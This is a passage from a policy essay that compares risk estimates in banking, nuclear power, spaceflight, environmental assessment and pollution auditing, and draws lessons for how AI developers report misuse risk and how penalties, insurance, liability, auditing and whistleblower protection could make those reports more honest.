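Regulators responded by giving banks' models less influence. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms introduced an output floor for total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines a bank's capital requirement. A bank's models cannot reduce this figure below 72.5% of what standard formulas give. A bank can still gain by understating its risk, but only until it reaches the floor. The floor also applies to banks whose risk really is below it, so regulators gave up some accuracy to limit the damage from false reports.

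The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the international standard for trading risk as of August 2026, keeps the three zones but closes several gaps. Banks must exclude fees and commissions from the profits they use in the test. They must count exceptions both for actual results and for the results they would have had if their holdings had not changed since the previous evening, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by omitting the figures for a bad day.

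Each trading desk must now also pass its own tests, so a good result on one desk can no longer hide a bad one on another. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year against a 99% VaR, or more than 30 against a 97.5% VaR. These limits are generous. By the Committee's 1996 table, a desk with five times the exception rate implied by a 99% VaR would still have about a 52% chance of staying within the first limit.

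A newer test compares two daily calculations of the profit or loss on a trading desk's holdings, so it doesn't depend on rare losses. One calculation comes from the risk model and the other from the bank's main pricing systems. If the two series differ too much over 250 days, the desk must use the standard formulas. A model that leaves out an important risk can therefore fail in an ordinary year, before that risk causes a large loss.

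The penalty for exceptions has hardly changed in relative terms. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2 instead of from 3 to 4, so the maximum increase is still one-third. Sizova argues that halving the largest addition, from 1 to 0.5, weakens the incentive to report truthfully, but the starting multiplier has halved too. Supervisors can also waive the penalty. In early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets, the American, European and Swiss authorities disregarded that quarter's exceptions. That was fair to banks with sound models, but it removed the penalty during a crisis, the kind of period in which Begley and colleagues had found the most understatement of risk.

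The Committee's standards bind banks only once they are adopted into national or European law, and adoption has been slow. In 2025 the European Union postponed its version of the new trading rules until January 2027.

### Without daily results

A bank produces 250 results a year for a supervisor to check, and an accurate bank can expect 2.5 exceptions among them. Fifteen AI developers would need almost 17 years to accumulate 250 developer-years. If each developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a misuse attack per year, the expected number of attacks over that whole period would be only 0.25. Counting attacks therefore cannot test misuse estimates even to the limited extent that counting exceptions tests VaR.

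The daily comparison of two profit figures is easier to adapt to AI because it tests a part of the model that produces results all the time. For example, a developer could forecast how many harmful requests its filters will miss in next month's red-teaming and compare the forecast with the actual count.

The German loan study also suggests a test that does not require waiting for an attack. Several developers could estimate the probability of misuse for the same model from the same evidence, when only one of them needs a low figure to release it. If the developer that needed the low figure repeatedly gave the lowest estimate, a regulator would have reason to suspect bias. But the regulator could not tell which developer was right, because it would have no record of outcomes like the thousands of actual defaults that Behn and colleagues could use to check both sets of estimates.

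## How accurate were nuclear and environmental risk assessments?

AI developers face a problem much more like the nuclear engineers' than the banks'. Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a disaster before any had happened, which they did by multiplying the chances of smaller failures. The world's power reactors have since run for more than 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), enough to test some of those estimates.

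### The 1975 reactor study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It focused mainly on core melts, in which the fuel overheats and can release large amounts of radioactivity. American reactors of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. That record showed only, by the 3/n rule, that a reactor's yearly chance of a melt was below about 1 in 67, so the team had to calculate a figure.

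It used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces back to the combinations of broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

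In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 emergencies, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. If a fire also disables both pumps in one emergency out of 1,000, each pump is still almost 99% reliable, but a core melt is eleven times as likely.

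The Reactor Safety Study examined thousands of accident paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, give or take a factor of five. For the 100 American reactors expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a core melt at one of them. The team admitted it could not prove it had covered every possible accident, but thought it had probably not missed any that would change the total risk much.

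### The 1978 review

The Commission then asked an outside panel to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study an honest effort with a sound basic method, but found its error bounds "greatly understated". They were sure that a factor of five was too small, but could not say what the right factor was, or even whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low.

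The panel found errors in both directions. The study probably gave too little weight to failures with a shared cause, which made its risk estimate too low. But it also borrowed cautious assumptions from regulation and gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the estimate too high. One procedure, called "smoothing", raised the estimate for no good reason. The panel remarked that the procedure would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

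The team estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down by taking the geometric mean of an upper and a lower bound that were very far apart. With made-up bounds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000, this method gives 1 in 10,000. Changing the lower bound to 1 in 100 million would reduce the estimate to 1 in 100,000, even with no new evidence about reactors. Lewis and colleagues called the practice "most deplorable" because the lower bound had no bearing on the real probability.

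The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that many of the others lacked, and it cut the calculated chance of a core melt from one type of accident tenfold.

Defenders of the study disagreed with its critics about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's mean estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so both sides thought the study had been overconfident.

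The Commission announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable, but the study's ranking of dangers proved more useful. In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had listed small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was paying them too little attention.

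### Predicted and observed core damage

Later researchers compared such predictions with the worldwide record. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counted eight commercial reactors with significant melting by the end of 2012, including three at Fukushima. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counted four accidents by the end of 2011.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
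|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, with three at Fukushima | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting's list | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| The 1975 prediction | | | 1 in 20,000 |

Raju's list and the one in *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) both include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju adds two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, while Rose and Sweeting add a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its member states' reports public for only 12 months, so Rose and Sweeting had no official list to use and relied on lists compiled by a newspaper and by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

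Even the shortest list, with four core melts, is hard to reconcile with the 1975 study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the expected number of core melts in 14,766 reactor-years is about 0.7, and the chance of four or more is about 0.7%. The observed rate is about 1 in 3,700, with a 95% interval from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442. The top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, would have been about right.

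However, the study covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor with a very different design. Rose and Sweeting count 3,731 American reactor-years through the end of 2011 and list one American core melt. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%. The American record therefore does not refute the American estimate, but it offers little support for it, because one melt in 3,731 reactor-years is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 147,000.

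Manufacturers have since published far lower figures for new designs. Raju cites 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for the French company Areva's EPR, 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. If all past reactors had been as safe as Areva says the EPR is, the chance of at least one core melt by 2012 would have been 1%.

Manufacturers can reply that the new reactors are safer than the old ones. Raju tested this by letting the accident rate fall as the industry gained experience, and still found the manufacturers' figures virtually impossible. But the test assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50, which largely ruled out the manufacturers' reply before any data were considered. If the accident rate had fallen steadily by a factor of 50 and averaged 1 in 1,906, the current rate would be about 1 in 24,000,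 still some 60 times the EPR figure.

The accident record is therefore a good reason to distrust the method behind these figures, but it cannot show how safe a new design is. Confirming the EPR figure by experience alone would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without a core melt, which is more than 9,000 years of operating the world's 443 reactors.

There is some evidence that nuclear accidents became less frequent. Rose and Sweeting found that the accident rate in Sovacool's list, which includes lesser accidents, fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. The newspaper's shorter list showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Both lists depend on which accidents became public. The United States had 54 known events, compared with about 15 expected from the rate elsewhere, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether it had more accidents or just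 better reporting.

The University of Sussex reports that researchers there and at ETH Zurich analysed more than 200 nuclear accidents and found that they had become substantially less frequent. But the researchers still estimated that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to happen once or twice a century. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) recommend supplementing risk models with statistics on less severe events, because the models are weakest at estimating absolute overall risk.

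### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, according to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger and its crew in January 1986. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

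The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two ended in disaster (Challenger and Columbia), a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used 30 years of flight experience and a current risk model to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme. According to a news report quoted by the space history website collectSPACE, they put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's final mission.

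Those figures may be too high. They imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights and only a 7% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. In fact, the first 24 succeeded and the 25th was lost. NASA may have been lucky, or the later analysts, who knew which parts had failed or nearly failed, may have overestimated the risk of the early flights.

The engineers' estimate was probably honest but perhaps ten times too low for the flights they were working on. It was still much closer than the managers' figure, and anyone who saw only that figure would not have known that the engineers disagreed. An AI developer would create the same problem by publishing its executives' estimate and withholding its red team's.

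### Environmental forecasts too vague to test

Many countries require the builders of dams, mines, roads and other large projects to predict the environmental effects before getting approval. Researchers have checked some of these predictions years later against what happened.

In *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (1987), Paul Culhane checked 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements. Most were not quantified. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were unambiguously close to the actual outcome. Many of the rest were too vague to be right or wrong, as is a "moderate" risk rating under the European code.

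Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) focused on numerical predictions that could be tested against monitoring data. Their accuracy, measured by how close each prediction came to the actual impact, averaged 44%. Predictions that underestimated the impact were further off, averaging 33% accuracy, compared with 53% where the impact was as predicted or milder.

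Neither audit shows how accurate environmental assessment is overall. Buckley had to leave out predictions that lacked numbers or monitoring data, and a company that expected bad results had a reason to avoid giving numbers or collecting data.

### Deepwater Horizon

Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the American regulator estimated in one assessment of drilling there that a large spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels. The government later estimated that about 4.9 million barrels had escaped from the well, more than 1,000 times as much, although a court reduced the figure to 4.0 million.

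The comparison is a little unfair to the regulator, because most oil spills are small and a few are enormous. An estimate of the most likely size can be correct and still be useless for planning for the worst spills.

BP, the company drilling the well, had also given a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day for an uncontrolled blowout, in an exploration plan that the regulator approved in 2009. The actual flow began at about 62,000, so BP had overestimated the rate. The rest of its assessment was wrong. BP treated a spill as unlikely and said that it could respond to the worst case, but the well flowed for 87 days. At BP's worst-case rate, the same 4.9 million barrels would have escaped in 30 days.

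A risk assessment can therefore combine a cautious number for one part of a risk with a very optimistic assumption about another. For example, an AI developer could assume that a biological attack would kill millions but take it for granted that its filters would stop every attacker.

### When the error is on the side of caution

Critics have often accused the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of the opposite bias. When the EPA lacks good evidence about a chemical, it uses default assumptions meant to protect health. For many substances that cause cancer in animals at high doses, it assumes that no dose is safe and draws a straight line from the high-dose results down to the low doses people encounter. It typically uses an upper bound on the slope of that line, and has acknowledged that the true risk may be lower or even zero.

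Combining several cautious assumptions can produce a very cautious estimate. Suppose a risk is the product of four independent, equally uncertain quantities that follow lognormal distributions. If the assessor picks a value for each that has only a 5% chance of being too low, the product has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low. Multiplication also works in the other direction, so a developer can lower a misuse estimate by slightly reducing the value at each step.

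Nobody can easily check how much the EPA's estimates overstate the risk. If a chemical gave one extra person in a million cancer, that case would be undetectable among the roughly 400,000 in every million Americans who develop cancer anyway. Some of the agency's practices can also understate risk. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the US National Research Council warned that the agency often, in effect, treated chemicals without enough data as posing no risk.

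Whether an assessment overstates or understates risk seems to depend heavily on who fills the gaps in the evidence and what they are trying to avoid. The EPA openly chose default assumptions meant to avoid missing a danger to health. NASA's managers had a launch schedule to keep, and BP wanted permission to drill. The reactor study was supposed to give realistic estimates, and its errors went both ways. Who pays the assessor may also matter, and researchers tested this in a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

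One big advantage of openly stated defaults is that critics can change them when they are wrong. A critic who knows that the EPA used an upper bound can replace it with a central estimate and recalculate the risk. Readers of NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 had no comparable assumption to adjust.

### Why the models went wrong

Some of the worst errors came from scenarios that were missing or badly modelled. In March 1975, seven months before the final reactor study appeared, a worker's mistake started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, and operators eventually lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves. The study still did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents.

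The study did include a calculation, which put the chance that the fire could have melted the core at 1 in 300. The calculation treated the failure of the last four valves as random in time, but those valves had stopped working because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues noted that by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

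Browns Ferry was also an example of failures with a shared cause, which can invalidate any estimate that multiplies small probabilities. Raju describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million by multiplying the chances that three major subsystems would fail, each once in 100 years. At Fukushima, the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 that year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

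Human action is hard to model because people can make an accident much worse or much better. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse. At Browns Ferry, a person started the fire, but the staff improvised and saved the reactor. Lewis and colleagues thought the reactor study had probably underestimated this ability to recover and might also have missed some serious human errors, and they saw no way to tell which effect was larger.

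Models of AI misuse risk have all these problems, and the people who build them are also tempted to use words that no outcome can contradict. AI systems are also more open-ended. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how their systems might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI model can contribute to harm in too many ways to list.

The biggest difference, though, is that misuse involves an adversary. The reactor study left out sabotage because its probability could not be estimated with any confidence. Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision, though they criticized much else in the study. A developer assessing misuse can't leave out deliberate attacks, because they are the risk it is trying to estimate.

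Misuse also differs from equipment failure because attackers seek out weak points, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological filters. A safeguard's average failure rate can therefore understate their chances of success. If the developer fixes one weak point, attackers will look for another, so even an accurate failure rate may soon be out of date.

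## Why would a developer understate risk, and what would reward candour?

A developer that reports a lower risk than it believes may gain an earlier release, lighter safeguards or cheaper insurance, and may have to pay a penalty later. If it cares only about money, understating pays when

G > pF / (1 + r)ᵗ

where G is the gain from the lower figure, p is the chance that someone detects and proves the understatement, F is the penalty, t is the number of years before the company pays, and r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future costs.

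Suppose understating risk lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty comes three years later and the discount rate is 10%, only a penalty above about $670 million would deter it. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which is slightly too low. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would not deter the company even if detection were certain and immediate.

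Dishonesty is hard to prove because a regulator has to show both that the estimate was too low and that the company believed a higher one. California's law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that never wrote down the higher figure has a good defence.

The formula also assumes that someone at the company deliberately understates the risk. If the cause is wishful thinking, a penalty can help only by giving the company a reason to check its own work.

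### When detection comes with the disaster

If only a catastrophe would expose the understatement, the chance of exposure is no higher than the chance of the catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the penalty must be at least $100 billion to deter a developer who would gain $100 million by understating the risk, and few companies could pay that much. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $500 billion could pay about 3% of such a loss.

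Bankruptcy also removes the extra penalty for having understated the risk, which is F in the formula. If the claims after a catastrophe would bankrupt an honest developer too, a dishonest one has nothing more to lose, so F is zero.

The AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses the extreme case in which a company destroys the world and it is too late to sue. Weil, a law professor, replied that the owners would die too, but that this would deter them much less than having to answer for eight billion deaths.

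### Why scoring is not enough

A regulator could instead charge developers according to the accuracy of their forecasts. But a developer that believes the risk is 1% and reports 0.1% adds only 0.000081 to its expected Brier loss, or about 0.014 to its expected logarithmic loss. To remove the incentive to understate, the charge for each point of loss (the stake) must therefore be more than 12,000 times the developer's gain from understating if the regulator uses the Brier score, and about 71 times that gain if it uses the logarithmic score. The table shows the stakes required if understating would earn the developer $10 million.

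| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest stake that deters | $123 billion | $711 million |
| Honest developer's charge if an attack happens | $121 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Extra charge for understating if an attack happens | $2.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Saving from understating if no attack happens | $12.2 million | $6.4 million |

No regulator could impose the Brier charges, which would ruin an honest developer after one attack. The logarithmic charges are more realistic, but they deter understatement only through the extra $1.6 billion charged after an attack. In years without an attack, a developer that understated its risk pays less than an honest one. If an attack would bankrupt the developer whatever it had reported, only the charges in years without an attack affect its decision, and those are lower if it reports a lower risk.

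Scoring requires a much smaller stake when events are frequent. Suppose a developer believes that each of 100 separate jailbreak attempts has a 20% chance of success, but reports 10%. Underreporting adds 0.01 to its expected Brier loss per attempt, or 1 in total, so a stake per point of loss slightly larger than its total gain from underreporting is enough to deter it.

### Where the pressure comes from

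Under the European code, a company that finds the risk of its own model unacceptable may not proceed. A small change to an estimate near the limit is therefore very valuable. If a company's limit were 1 in 1,000 and its honest estimate were 1.2 in 1,000, reducing the estimate by a sixth would allow it to release the model.

Competitors add to the pressure. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

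The change may make Anthropic's estimates more honest. A company that has promised to stop above a certain level of risk has a strong reason to report a figure below that level, and the reason is weaker if the company may continue as long as its rivals do. But the public loses the promise to stop.

Investors may have to pay for legal claims against developers. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. A developer that published a 1% chance of catastrophe could worry investors even if its rivals privately believed their own risk was the same.

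Candour also attracts bad publicity. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological filters, a headline about 133 million chats followed. A company that had never looked for such a gap would have had nothing to disclose.

### The legal risk of writing a number down

Lawyers may advise a developer to avoid numbers because a written estimate can show that the company knew about a danger. Besides compensation, American juries can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. *Corporate risk analysis*, a 2000 article by the economist Viscusi, tested whether juries punish companies for having analysed a risk.

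Viscusi gave almost 500 adults who were eligible for jury service a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per car, but chose not to. Every participant read that a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, but groups read different accounts of what analysis the company had done. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the results and those of a follow-up study, which supplied the last two rows of the table.

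| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Used the regulator's value of $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Never used an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained how similar analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

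The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi attributes this to participants wanting to send a message by exceeding whatever figure the company had used.

Viscusi also cites real verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after a fuel-tank fire burned six people. In a 1973 memo, an engineer had valued each death at $200,000, which made preventing such fires worth $2.20 per new car. Moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that a proper value for each life would have put the benefit at $77 per car, so GM should have moved the tank. The jury may therefore have been punishing a bad decision as well as the analysis behind it.

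Viscusi thinks such verdicts led carmakers to stop analysing safety. When GM later investigated its failure to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, the 315-page report mentioned no safety studies of the switch, and GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect". His explanation is plausible, but a company hiding a known fault would also have reason to avoid the word.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts that participants punished corporations for the analysis, but argues that such simulations cannot show how large the effect is in real trials. He also suggests that jurors may reject trading lives for money, in which case the result reflects a disagreement about values rather than a mistake. Punitive damages are also rare, and Multinational Monitor (1999) reports an estimate by the legal scholar David Luban that juries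 award them in about 3% of the cases plaintiffs win.

Viscusi tested comparisons of lives with costs, so his results do not show that juries would punish a company for stating a probability alone. The closest parallel to those comparisons in AI is in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which under its policy must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In Viscusi's experiment, the company that did no analysis had thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant. That is close to a rating of "low", and a lawyer who compared the $1 million award with the $10 million one would probably recommend that rating over a numerical estimate.

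### Reasons to overstate

A developer can also gain from overstating risk. Customers and investors may take a dangerous model to be a powerful one, and a high estimate may encourage strict rules that burden smaller rivals more. Staff who assess risk are likely to get more blame for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm. Banks overstated their trading risk in calm years, perhaps to avoid questions from supervisors.

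However, a developer that makes alarming claims may invite stricter regulation. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, write that the announcement of Claude Mythos led even some people who had favoured light regulation to consider requiring approval before a model's release.

Both motives can affect the same report. A developer might exaggerate what its model can do, which impresses customers, and then exaggerate how well its safeguards work, which lowers the final risk estimate. It might also exaggerate the danger from rivals' models, because a higher baseline makes its own contribution look smaller. An outsider looking for bias should therefore start with the figure that determines whether the company can release the model.

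### Changing who pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on how to make risk reports more honest comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably invented some readings.

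Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Over two years, they followed 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
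- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Of the factories under the old system, auditors reported that 93% met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

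The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

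Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every factory in the new system got it at once. Factories also faced a real threat of punishment, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the trial.

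Proposals for AI audits often keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors. Weil notes that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, typically under this same arrangement. Supporters expect the government to revoke the licences of lenient auditors. Weil replies that a government able to judge the auditors' work would have less need for private auditors.

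The Gujarat system would work well for some parts of an AI risk estimate. A second team can repeat a red-team test much as the colleges repeated pollution readings. But nobody can repeat a measurement of the chance that a terrorist starts an epidemic, so an auditor could still be lenient about that figure without being caught. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but a regulator with only three or four qualified AI auditors would keep sending the same ones back to the same developers.

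### Insurance

A paid auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to accept a low risk estimate. Weil would replace the auditor with an insurer that loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose a developer must buy $1 billion of cover against a certain kind of attack. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, the insurer needs a premium of at least $10 million to cover its expected losses. If the developer persuades it that the chance is 0.1%, the premium could fall to $1 million and the insurer would lose an average of $9 million a year. The insurer therefore has a direct reason to question a low estimate.

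This works only for losses that the insurer can pay and that are likely enough to affect the price. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds $100,000 to the premium for $1 billion of cover. If ordinary claims cost $20 million a year, nobody could tell from the premium whether the insurer put the chance at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect such risks. He wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones.

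Insurers also lack data. CSIS, a think tank, reports that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of whether a risk is insurable: insurers cannot put a limit on the largest loss, estimate how often losses happen, or see how their customers use AI. More than 60 insurers asked in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and specialist cover usually stops at $25 million to $50 million per customer. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover could reach the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

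Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers need only a price they are willing to accept, and they can charge more where the evidence is thin. This is a good argument that insurance is possible, but a premium that includes a large extra charge for uncertainty is a poor estimate of the probability of a loss. At best it gives a rough upper limit. An insurer that accepts $50 million a year for $1 billion of cover presumably thinks the annual chance of paying in full is below 5%.

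Carpenter and colleagues propose a different use of insurers' skills. They want the government to run an exercise for AI catastrophes similar to one in the American terrorism insurance programme. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Estimated losses in another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

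The exercise would produce estimates from hundreds of companies that have no AI model to release. But insurers would estimate only the cost of an attack that the government had already described. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and the insurers would supply only the last of these. A developer could accept their figure and still understate the risk a hundredfold by underestimating the other two.

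Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of past cases is the main obstacle to insuring AI. This gap matters less for their exercise than for setting premiums, because insurers already know what destroyed buildings, lost business and disability claims cost, whatever caused them. They also recognise the harder problem that an AI catastrophe might spread worldwide or trigger others, so a scenario with a fixed list of damage would miss much of the loss.

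Investors could put a price on the probability of a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Unlike an insurer, the investors put up the money in advance, so a disaster cannot leave them unable to pay. They would still have to guess the probability from the same limited evidence, and partly from what the developer told them.

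A government could also charge developers for risk without asking them to estimate it. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based mainly on the computing power used. Understating the risk of misuse would not lower a developer's fee, but better safeguards would not lower it either.

### Liability and safe harbours

Compulsory insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law first makes them liable for those costs, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

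The kind of liability affects what a company wants to write down. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the company was careless, and a high internal estimate of the risk helps them do so. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability for advanced AI, which the law already applies to blasting with dynamite. The company would then pay for the harm even if it had been careful, so hiding an estimate would not reduce the compensation it owed, although the estimate could still increase punitive damages.

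Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer almost caused. The developer could pay these while still solvent, which partly solves the bankruptcy problem. But if the court relied on each developer's own risk estimate, a developer that had put the risk at 1% would pay ten times as much as one that had put it at 0.1%. To avoid punishing candour, the court would need an independent estimate.

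A proposal published by Lawfare would make the leading AI companies share any damages that one of them could not pay. Each company's share would depend on a measure of its riskiness, such as its computing power and AI revenue. Rivals would then have a financial reason to challenge a developer's implausibly low estimate. They might also exaggerate a competitor's risk to slow it down.

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. Under Viscusi's proposal, victims could not use a company's risk analysis as evidence if the analysis followed the government's methods and showed that a safety measure cost more than it was worth. The company would lose this protection if the analysis showed that the measure was worthwhile and the company still rejected it.

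*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a much broader safe harbour, proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, that would shield certified developers from civil liability when customers misused their models. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have offered a similar shield. Such a shield would give developers less to lose by admitting a high estimate, but it would also remove much of their reason to reduce the risk. Weil warns that developers would do only what was needed to earn it.

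Viscusi's version suits misuse estimates better, because it protects the estimate without excusing the decision to release a model. A legislature could withdraw the protection from any developer that hid contrary evidence. Victims, however, would lose evidence they might need. If MacCoun is right that jurors object to the trade-off itself, the safe harbour would also hide that trade-off from them.

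### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know that a company's private estimate is higher than its published one. If ten employees know this and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. In the $100 million example at the start of this section, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 40% would cut the necessary penalty to about $330 million, well within the European maximum. If legal protection doubled each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 65%.

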